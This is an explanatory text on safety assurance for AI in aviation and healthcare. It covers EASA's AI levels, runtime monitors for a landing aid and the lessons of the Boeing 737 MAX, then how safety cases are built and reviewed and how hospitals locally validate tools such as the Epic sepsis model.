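EASA uses a separate scale for how decisions are shared between person and machine. A small error by a system that only gives advice can be catastrophic, while a fully automatic one may do something harmless, so a developer has to place its product on both scales. The examples here are invented:

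| AI level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Organises stored flight data |
| 1A | Augments what a person can perceive or analyse | Outlines the runway on a screen |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Recommends breaking off the landing |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person, who can override it | Steers along a path the pilots have chosen |
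| 2B | Collaborates with a person, who can override it | Works out a change of route together with the pilots |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Flies a cargo aircraft watched from the ground |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Flies a drone that nobody is watching |

The landing aid is probably at Level 2A. EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, so the pilots remain accountable for the operation even while the system steers. EASA says Level 3 will need separate thought.

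How much people rely on the output also matters for AI tools used on the ground. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that a tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no qualification, meaning formal acceptance for a particular use, if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

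Suppose a maintenance company uses AI to look for cracks in 1,000 X-ray images, and the tool marks 50. If an inspector examines only those 50, nobody has verified the other 950, and the tool needs qualification. If she examines all 1,000 with the marks already visible, her check is hardly independent of the tool. If she reads every image before seeing the marks, the tool might need no qualification and could still point out cracks she had missed, but it would save her no time.

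### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The consultation lasted three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal would add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation rules. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports.

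Besides general requirements, EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, calls for guidance on how to comply and for changes to particular rules on aircraft design, airline operations, pilot licensing, air traffic control and airports. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, regards "black box" systems as unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Taken literally, this would rule out the landing aid's neural network however well it performed. EASA, by contrast, accepts that developers may be unable to fully explain how such a system works, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

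On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers Level 3, including operations where no person is present. The comment period closed on 12 August.

The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, would give developers a more detailed method. The committee began work in 2019. By August 2025 it was on its seventh draft, was dealing with about 1,800 ballot comments, and hoped to publish in June 2026. On 27 October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

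The 2025 draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. For aircraft it went up to level C, as EASA does, but for air traffic control it went one level above EASA's initial limit. It left out human factors and information security, which have separate reports that EUROCAE also lists as drafts.

The FAA has taken a more gradual approach. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles for introducing AI safely (AIN, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, 2024). It makes the system designer and the AI developer, "not the AI itself", responsible for meeting the requirements (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*). The roadmap also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps adapting and may become less safe than it was when approved.

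Unmanned Airspace reported at the time that the FAA wanted developers of individual projects to disclose their use of AI early and discuss a route to certification, and that the agency planned to be directly involved because such projects are novel. The FAA agrees with EASA about the underlying problem, stating on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Developers in the United States therefore have to negotiate much of the replacement with the agency.

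### A monitor that can take over

The landing aid's developer can also limit the damage from a wrong output by adding a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the system during flight and hands control to a simpler system if it detects a problem. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on US research done between 2021 and 2024, examines this approach among others. It concludes that aviation still needs new certification processes and significant advances in assurance.

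The monitor first checks that the aircraft is approaching a listed runway in daylight, and that the airport reports at least five kilometres' visibility. During the approach it compares the camera system's estimate of the aircraft's position with one from satellite navigation and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. If the two differ by more than 30 metres for one second, the monitor disconnects the camera system and a conventional autopilot climbs away. The same happens if the monitor loses the satellite signal, because it can no longer check the camera system's estimate.

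The monitor's great advantage is that engineers can write and trace every rule in it. Its position estimate also does not need to be as precise as the camera system's. An estimate that is off by ten metres would be useless for guiding a touchdown but good enough to show that the aircraft is heading for a taxiway 150 metres from the runway.

An aircraft keeps descending during a handover. An airliner flying at 70 metres a second on a normal three-degree path descends about 3.7 metres every second. If the monitor needs one second to confirm a disagreement and the autopilot needs two to respond, the aircraft loses 11 metres before it starts to pull up, and perhaps 15 more before it stops descending. That leaves 34 metres to spare if the error appears at a height of 60 metres, but an error at 20 metres leaves too little height to recover. The developer therefore has good reason to end the camera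 system's role at 60 metres.

The developer has to search for causes that could make both the camera system and the monitor fail. Suppose the camera system makes a dangerous error on one approach in 10,000 and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in 10 million approaches. But if one in a hundred of the dangerous errors has a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as a wrong runway position in a database that both use, one gets through about once in 900,000 approaches.

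False alarms also matter. If the monitor interrupts one good approach in 200, an airline with 100,000 approaches a year will have about 500 unnecessary climbs and ten justified ones. Crews might distrust the monitor, and every extra climb uses fuel and adds to the traffic around the airport. Raising the limit from 30 metres to 50 would reduce false alarms but let larger errors go undetected.

Conventional rules sometimes let a developer assign a part a lower assurance level because an independent part backs it up. Issue 02 allows no such reduction for the items within an AI component. The landing aid's developer therefore probably cannot use the monitor to bring its neural network down from level A to level C. It would instead have to argue that the effect of a wrong output would be no worse than "major", most obviously because pilots in daylight with good visibility would see that the path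 was wrong and take over. Automation bias is one reason to doubt this, and Boeing relied on a similar argument for the 737 MAX.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Software that used no machine learning caused the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. To compensate, the company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed it too high relative to the airflow. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from one sensor set off MCAS repeatedly.

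Boeing classed the hazard of MCAS acting when it should not as "major" in normal flight, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 safety recommendation report on the accidents. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it, if necessary by following an existing procedure to cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface. Under that classification, MCAS could depend on one sensor at a time even though the aircraft had two.

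Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator but reproduced only the unwanted movement. On the real aircraft, a faulty sensor also shook the control column and triggered speed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, compared with the usual assumption of four seconds, and had called the result catastrophic.

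The assumption was plausible. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power and landed safely. But a safety assessment also has to cover ordinary crews who are performing below their best.

The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. American law lets the agency delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, and it delegated much of the work on the MAX. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface roughly four times as far. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that Boeing had not updated all the certification documents to reflect such changes.

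Delegation is hard to avoid because a regulator cannot employ as many specialists on each aircraft as its manufacturer does, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design better. Delegation is most dangerous when the same company makes an assumption, tests it and approves it on the regulator's behalf.

Pilots knew even less about MCAS, because the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manual. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. An alert meant to warn crews when the two sensors disagreed also did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not plan to fix it until 2020.

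Giving pilots more information was not enough to prevent the second crash. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with the fault. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the surface by hand.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower the pilots' controls. Pilots must train for the failure in a simulator.

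In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without the pilots' input, including how those systems can fail. It also requires the FAA to check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating approval of that feature.

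Learning assurance would not have prevented these accidents, because the MCAS software did what Boeing had designed it to do. The mistake was in the hazard classification, which AI developers also have to get right before they start on data and training. EASA now tells regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and Issue 02 asks developers to test whether users can oversee the system.

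For the landing aid, this would mean putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator, steering the aircraft towards the wrong strip of concrete with every alarm the fault would trigger, and timing their response. Even if all 30 crews in a test took over in time, the developer could use the zero-failure rule to exclude only failure rates above about 10%. To support the claim that pilots will catch the error, the developer would need to test many more crews or add a monitor that does not depend on them.

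## Writing and reviewing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Test reports are not enough without an explanation of why, taken together, they justify using the system. A safety case should also make its assumptions explicit so that others can question them. Much of Boeing's reasoning about the 737 MAX depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly correct MCAS, but few people outside the company were in a position to question it. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms, and the Ministry of Defence requires them for military aircraft.

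### The parts of the argument

Suppose a company sells software that sorts photographs of moles. A nurse in a hospital's skin clinic takes each photograph through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light, and the software labels the mole suspicious or not. Patients with suspicious moles see a dermatologist within two weeks. A dermatologist also looks at all the remaining photographs within two weeks and can call patients in. The main danger is that the software and the dermatologist both miss a melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread quickly, and the patient goes untreated.

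A safety case for this software has the following parts. The last column shows each part's shape in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing safety cases that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

| Part | What it is | Example | Shape in GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | The software flags at least 95% of melanomas | Rectangle, called a goal |
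| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | Adults, photographed through one of three listed dermatoscopes | Rounded rectangle |
| Argument | The reason why the evidence or smaller claims support a larger claim | The test photographs resemble the clinic's, so the test result should hold there | Parallelogram, called a strategy |
| Evidence | A result or record | A test on 400 melanomas | Circle, called a solution |
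| Assumption | Something the author takes as true without proving it | The dermatologist will catch nine in ten of the melanomas the software misses | Oval marked "A" |

The main claim goes at the top of the diagram, and arrows lead down from each claim to whatever supports it. A small diamond under a claim means that the author has not supported it yet. A reader can start from any claim and follow the arrows down to the test results, which are drawn as circles. But an arrow records only the author's opinion that one thing supports another, so a diagram can look finished, with every branch ending in a circle, even if one of the circles is a test of the wrong dermatoscope.

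### A small case for the mole classifier

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out York's method for building such a case in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages run alongside the model's development, and it supplies reusable patterns of argument. The method is for models that learn from labelled examples before anyone uses them, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, so it would not cover mole software that kept learning in the clinic. The full case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, has 34 items of evidence. The case below has only a few, and its figures are invented.

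The first stage is scoping, in which the company works out how much of the clinic's safety depends on the model. Suppose the hospital decides that the clinic should miss no more than one melanoma in 200. No test can show whether that rate is acceptable, so the case should name the people who chose it. If the dermatologist catches nine in ten of the software's misses, the software can be allowed to miss up to one in 20. If she catches only half, the clinic could miss one in 40, five times its limit, even though the software meets its requirement.

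The company then writes requirements for the model, which under AMLAS always cover performance and robustness. The software must flag at least 95% of melanomas. It must do so on every colour of skin, and even when the picture is slightly blurred or hair crosses the mole. It must also leave at least 60% of harmless moles unflagged, since software that flagged every mole would meet the first requirement but send patients with harmless moles to the clinic. The evidence at this stage is a review of the requirements by dermatologists who did not write them.

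In the third stage, data management, the company has to show that its photographs are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It collected them at eight hospitals, and a laboratory confirmed every melanoma under a microscope. Doctors rarely remove moles that look harmless, so the company is less sure about those. It followed those patients for two years to see whether any developed cancer. In the fourth stage, model learning, the company records why it chose this type of model and these settings, and how each version did on a set of internal test photographs.

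Next, a separate team verifies the finished model by testing it on photographs that the developers have never seen. The model flags 390 of 400 melanomas, or 97.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 95.5% to 98.6%. This result supports the 95% claim for photographs like these, but not for every skin colour, because only 12 of the 400 melanomas are on dark skin. The model flags all 12, but under the zero-failure rule this excludes only sensitivities below about 78%.

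The evidence is weakest at the sixth stage, deployment, where the company has to show that these results will hold in the hospital's own clinic. In a two-week trial there, nurses took 150 photographs, three of them of melanomas, and the software flagged all three. Three successes rule out only sensitivities below about 37%. The trial also could not show how many of the software's misses the dermatologist would catch, because the software missed none. The verification test's results on 400 melanomas apply to this hospital only if its photographs and staff are similar enough to those in the test, and the case contains almost no evidence that they are.

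*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) gives good reasons to worry about this step. It cites a study of software that classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians did when the images resembled its training data, but did much worse on images from elsewhere. It also reviews 22 demonstration projects supported by York's assurance programme and finds that only one had applied a method for studying the wider work setting. Researchers on that project observed and interviewed people in the Welsh ambulance service to work out how the service should use an AI system first piloted in Copenhagen. Habli also co-wrote AMLAS, so this criticism does not come from a rival school.

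In the skin clinic, a similar study would mean watching how nurses take photographs on a busy afternoon and checking whether the dermatologist opens the pictures the software labelled harmless.

### Two safety cases for one product

The English health service already divides this work between developer and operator. Standard DCB0129 applies to the developer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that uses it. Each has to write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety. The developer can reuse its case for every customer, but each hospital has to assess the product in its own setting, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*.

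In its case, the developer also lists precautions it relies on the hospital to take. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* calls these "transferred" controls. It says hospitals have a right to request the developer's report and should make sure the transferred controls are in place. The mole company might transfer two controls, requiring nurses to use a listed dermatoscope and a dermatologist to review unflagged photographs within two weeks.

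Suppose the hospital replaced its dermatoscopes last year with a model not on the list, and its dermatologists take eight weeks to review photographs. Staff writing their own case would discover both problems as soon as they looked for evidence. If they copied the developer's wording instead, they would state as fact that a dermatologist reviews every unflagged photograph within two weeks, when the developer had made this a condition of safe use.

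Copying the developer's hazard analysis also makes one check look like two. If the developer overlooked 20 of 100 hazards, a fresh analysis by the hospital that found half of those would leave ten, while a copy would leave all 20. Nobody would look for the hazards that exist only at this hospital, either.

Oskrochi and colleagues report that some organisations adapt a template as little as possible or take over another organisation's entire case. Some suppliers offer hospitals a draft. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for a program that records patients' consent to treatment, summarises the safety evidence "as considered by" a healthcare organisation, and the hospital fills in the name. A template can save a small hospital a lot of work, and it does little harm if the hospital has to enter its own measurements, such as how long reviews take. Flashman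 (2026), digital chief of the charity Patient Safety Learning, argues in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* that the standards are the right instrument but that people have reduced them to paperwork for procurement.

Missing safety cases may be a more common problem than copied ones. In 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 health service organisations, which reported 14,747 digital products in use. Where the replies gave enough detail, 17.3% of the products had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had none. Products without a documented case may still be safe, and most of these products were probably not AI. Some of the researchers sell clinical safety services, so they have an interest in the problem looking serious. But the organisations supplied the figures, and they had little reason to understate their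 compliance.

One cause is a shortage of clinical safety officers. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, an account of the researchers' follow-up in August 2026, reports that hospital trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers on average. The earlier study found an average of 107 products per trust. At 220 working days a year, that leaves fewer than three days a year for each product. The organisations' written comments suggested that 1.3 was an overestimate, because most officers also had other duties.

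The versions of the standards now in force date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which generally means that a hospital has to consider the standards and needs a good reason to depart from them. Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements, which overstates this duty. Parliament has since changed the law to allow binding standards, for health and care bodies from July 2025 and for IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers.

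NHS England consulted the public on those revisions from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It plans to publish a summary of the answers and its proposed approach before it revises anything. Its focus groups had already identified AI as a gap, and NHS England asked whether the guidance should cover AI and whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. If they stopped applying to medical devices, hospitals would lose an explicit duty to assess products like the mole software locally, unless another rule replaced it.

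### How a reviewer attacks a case

A good reviewer supposes that the main claim is false and asks how all the evidence could still look the way it does. Each answer is a possible defeater, a reason why the inference may fail. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, separates defeaters by what they attack. For the mole software, a reviewer might raise these:

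- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. Another hospital tried the software and it flagged only 41 of 50 melanomas.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Some of the 400 verification photographs show patients who also appear in the training data.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the link between them. The 400 results are correct, but the melanomas came from specialist clinics, where they tend to be larger and easier to recognise.

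The company can answer a defeater with new evidence or narrow the claim, for example by excluding small moles from the intended use. If it does neither, the doubt remains and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

An assumption has no evidence to inspect, but the reviewer can work out how wrong it could be before the conclusion fails. If the software misses 2.5% of melanomas, as it did in verification, the dermatologist has to catch 80% of those misses to keep the clinic within its limit of one in 200. If it misses 4.5%, the upper end of the confidence interval, she has to catch 89%. The safety case assumes that she catches 90%, which leaves some margin at the first rate and almost none at the second.

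The hospital could then measure the real figure. It might collect 50 photographs of melanomas that the software had missed elsewhere, mix them into the dermatologists' ordinary work with the label "not suspicious" showing, and count how many the dermatologists catch.

The reviewer should also ask what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Suppose the software either works well in this clinic or works badly because the dermatoscopes are different, and both seem equally likely. The company offers to test it on more photographs from its original eight hospitals. Good software would pass that test 95% of the time, but software that fails only with the new dermatoscopes would pass 90% of the time, because the hospitals took these photographs with the old ones. A pass would therefore raise the probability that the software works in this clinic only from 50% to 51%. If the company used the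 clinic's own photographs instead, good software might still pass 95% of the time and the faulty software only 20%, so a pass would raise the probability to 83%. A reviewer who only counted successful tests would treat both passes as equally strong evidence.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod, and QinetiQ, as independent adviser, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

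Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws that caused the fire, and that competent work on it would have prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ supported the work without reading the reports.

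Thirty years of flying is evidence that would rule out many common faults. But this fire needed fuel to escape in one particular place while the duct was hot, and decades could easily pass without that happening. Until the day of the fire, a Nimrod with the flaw would have had much the same record as one without it. Air-to-air refuelling, which contributed to the risk, was also a modification from the 1980s.

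English hospitals use similar reasoning. Oskrochi and colleagues quote a council of clinical safety officers, which argued in 2024 that systems probably pose less risk if they have run for many years without trouble. This is plausible for faults that staff would notice. But Oskrochi and colleagues also report that one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates the risk of heart attack and stroke, gave wrong scores from 2009 to 2016. The error affected more than 260,000 people, and a doctor looking at a single score could not have seen that it was wrong.

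Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the system do more of the work.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor of engineering at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and pay less attention to evidence that it is not. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, early enough to change the design.

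The two tasks can lead people to read the same results differently. A team that has to show that the mole software is safe reports that it flagged 390 of 400 melanomas. A team looking for danger starts with the ten it missed. It might find that seven of them were pale melanomas, which lack the usual dark colour, and that the test set contained only 20 pale melanomas. The software's sensitivity for pale melanomas would then be 65%, which can't be seen from the overall figure of 97.5%.

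Leveson is probably right about the bias, but it affects more than safety cases. Boeing's analysis of MCAS followed the ordinary certification rules, and the company still chose the convenient assumption about its pilots. Anyone who needs an approval has a reason to prefer favourable evidence, whatever format the regulator asks for. Her point about timing is harder to answer. The mole company can collect more photographs of pale melanomas if it learns about them before it trains the final model, but if it learns a week before launch, it will be tempted to argue that they are rare.

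### Writing the doubts into the case

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept much of this criticism and want to make safety cases more demanding. Their proposal, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), asks writers of safety cases to search for defeaters as they write and keep each one in the case with its answer. Writers should judge evidence by how well it distinguishes the claim from its opposite, as in the comparison of the two tests above. Each step should be strong enough that no credible new information would overturn it. Where a step falls short, writers should record the remaining doubt and assess what would follow if it proved correct.

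For the mole software, such an entry might state that nobody has measured how many of the software's misses the dermatologists catch. It might add that, at a miss rate of one in 20, the clinic would exceed its limit fivefold if they caught only half the misses. It might also record that the hospital's medical director accepted this risk for three months while staff collected the data. If a patient is harmed in the fourth month, an investigator can see who knew about the doubt and what they had promised to do.

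Authors can record only the doubts that occur to them. A team that has never thought of pale melanomas will not list them, and a reader who sees 60 answered objections might not look for a missing one. An independent reviewer can help if she has the time, the test data and no stake in the outcome. Being independent on paper, as QinetiQ was, is not enough. A hospital could check its reviewer by occasionally giving her a safety case with five deliberate mistakes and counting how many she finds.

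Developers that are open about their doubts can also lose sales. Suppose one developer states that its software has not been tested on children or on dark skin, and a rival with the same gaps does not mention them. A busy purchasing team may well choose the rival. Hospitals could reduce this problem by requiring every bidder to list its known doubts in the same format, and by treating an empty list as a reason for concern.

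### Evidence that safety cases work

Very little research shows whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson complained in 2011 that nobody had carefully compared them with other approaches. A report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), drew on more than 50 publications and interviews with about a dozen practitioners. It organised the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits, but most of that evidence came from experience and individual projects rather than comparisons of accident rates.

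The best study in health care, *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati et al., 2024), examined 13 safety cases that British clinical teams had written about their own services, and drew on 143 interviews. The cases covered the treatment of patients rather than software. Writing them helped teams find hazards, including some that had been hidden. But it took scarce skill and time, and the teams could not fix some of the problems they found. Senior managers also had to choose between addressing these possible harms and addressing problems that had already hurt people. The study is reasonable evidence that writing safety cases uncovers hazards, but it did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

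The effect of safety cases is difficult to judge from national experience. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. It also required emergency valves on pipelines and moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so a fall in accidents afterwards could have several causes.

The English health service has enough digital products for a better test of whether safety cases reduce serious incidents. NHS England could fund full-time safety officers at some hospitals before others, choosing the order at random. Simply comparing hospitals that comply today with those that don't would be misleading, because a hospital that writes good safety cases is probably careful in other ways. Suppose 2% of products cause a serious incident each year and a proper safety case would halve that. A one-year trial with about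 2,300 products in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The chance would be somewhat lower in practice because products in the same hospital share staff and systems.

Such a trial would need a reliable count of incidents, but hospitals with a new safety officer would probably report more at first because someone was looking for them. It would also need a list of the products in use, which some of the organisations that Oskrochi and colleagues contacted said they did not have.

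## How hospitals test an AI system before using it

To write its own half of a safety case, a hospital needs evidence from its own patients and staff as well as the developer's test results. It collects this evidence through local validation. A careful hospital would first decide what the sepsis alert is for. It would then test the alert on old records, run it in the background on live data, choose a threshold and try the alert on a few wards. Before seeing any results, it would write down which ones would lead it to reject the alert.

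### Deciding what the alert should change

The hospital first has to decide who will do what when the alert sounds, because this determines how early the alert has to sound and how many false alarms the hospital can accept. It could ask the ward nurse to examine the patient within 15 minutes, or have a small emergency team go through a list of flagged patients every four hours. The team can tolerate more false alarms than the nurse, because it can dismiss many of them from the list alone. But the team may see a warning too late if it comes only an hour before the patient becomes seriously ill.

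### Testing on past records

Analysts can then run last year's admissions through the software and compare its warnings with what happened. They must give the software only what was in the record at the time. If a nurse took a blood sample at two in the morning and the laboratory filed the result at six, they have to withhold the result until the replay reaches six.

The analysts also have to count separately the warnings that came after staff had already acted. Suppose 1,000 of last year's 20,000 patients had sepsis and the alert flagged 800 of them, but 300 of those only after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. The alert's sensitivity is 80%, but it could have led to earlier treatment for only 500 patients, or 50% of those with sepsis. If it also raised 1,900 false alarms, there were nearly four for each useful warning.

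To test a sepsis alert, a hospital has to decide which patients in its records had sepsis. Two clinicians could each read the same random sample of 200 records without seeing the alert's scores. The more often they disagree, the less the hospital can trust the labels on the other records. If the hospital adjusts the model to its own patients, it should do so with records from one period and test the model on records from a later one.

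### Running the alert silently

In a silent trial, the alert runs on live data and stores its warnings, but nobody treating patients sees them. Old records are usually tidier than live ones because staff have since corrected errors and filled gaps. Analysts can check for differences by scoring patients live and again from the stored records a month later. If the scores disagree, the live data are probably arriving late or incomplete. For example, one ward's monitors might not be sending their readings to the record at all.

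The trial also shows what happens to patients when the alert does not influence their care. Once nurses can see the warnings, they may order more blood tests, and early treatment may prevent some of the cases the alert predicted.

Small hospitals need a long time to collect enough cases. A hospital with 20 septic patients a month has 60 after three months. If the alert flags 48 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 68% to 88%.

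### Choosing a threshold

The hospital can use these results to choose the score at which the alert sounds. For 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis, the invented alert might perform like this:

| Threshold | Septic patients flagged | False alarms | Extra false alarms for each extra septic patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 38 | |
| 40 | 40 | 95 | About 6 |
| 20 | 45 | 190 | 19 |

The last column is the most useful because it shows how much more work it takes to find each additional patient. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each false alarm, lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 adds about 16 hours of work and finds five more patients. Clinicians have to judge whether that is the best use of those hours.

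### Trying it with staff

A hospital runs a pilot to find out whether staff will respond to the alert, which the earlier tests do not show. It switches the alert on in a few wards and records how long nurses take to answer, what they do, and how soon septic patients get antibiotics. Suppose nurses answer 18 of 20 alerts within 15 minutes during the day but only 9 of 20 at night. Adding night staff might fix this, but improving the model would not.

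The hospital should choose the pilot wards at random if it can. Wards that volunteer are likely to have keener staff, so the alert may work less well on other wards. A pilot of this size is far too small to show whether the alert reduces deaths.

### Agreeing when to say no

The grounds for refusing the alert might be:

- It flags fewer than 60% of septic patients before staff have acted.
- It raises more than four false alarms for each useful warning.
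- Nurses answer fewer than 80% of alarms within 15 minutes, by day or by night.

The alert in these examples would fail on sensitivity and on the response at night. Without written limits, the hospital might still accept it. By the end of a pilot, staff have spent months on the project and managers may have announced it, so a sensitivity of 50% could easily look like a good start. The hospital should also specify whether the limits apply to the measured figure or to the lower end of its confidence interval. In the silent trial above, the alert would pass a limit of 70% on its measured sensitivity of 80%, but fail on the lower end of 68%.

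A hospital also has to be able to refuse a system in practice. Someone who did not propose the purchase should decide whether to use it, and the contract should let the hospital leave after a failed test without paying for the full term.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known example of local validation involves a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which has since released a new version. Epic sells electronic health record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used at the time, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic released the model, which calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

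Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation in 2021. They studied 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at the hospital's own threshold:

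| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 33% |
| Specificity | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% |
| Share of all stays with an alert | 18% |

These percentages imply that the model flagged about 840 of the stays with sepsis, missed 1,700 and raised about 6,100 false alarms.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. They found 0.63, while Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

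Another hospital could not simply adopt Michigan's positive predictive value. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 patients would produce these alerts:

| Frequency of sepsis | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 23 | 158 | 13% |
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% |

The first row differs slightly from the published 12% because the exact frequency of sepsis at Michigan was 6.6%. Where 2% of patients develop sepsis, staff would have to examine about 26 flagged patients, instead of eight, to find one case.

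### Epic's reply

According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning that hospitals must do before real use. Epic also said the researchers' low threshold suited a rapid response team, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would want a higher one with fewer false alarms.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about false alarms, since the right threshold depends on who responds, but it does not answer the complaint about missed patients. With a higher threshold, the model would still have missed the two-thirds it missed before, and probably others as well. The AUC would not have changed either, because it is calculated across all thresholds.

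Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had criticized the model for identifying only 7% of septic patients whom clinicians had missed. The two sides seem to be describing the same patients, since 183 is 7% of 2,552. The model flagged about 6,900 stays, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients for each of the 183. A hospital with a dedicated team might accept that workload, but a busy ward probably would not.

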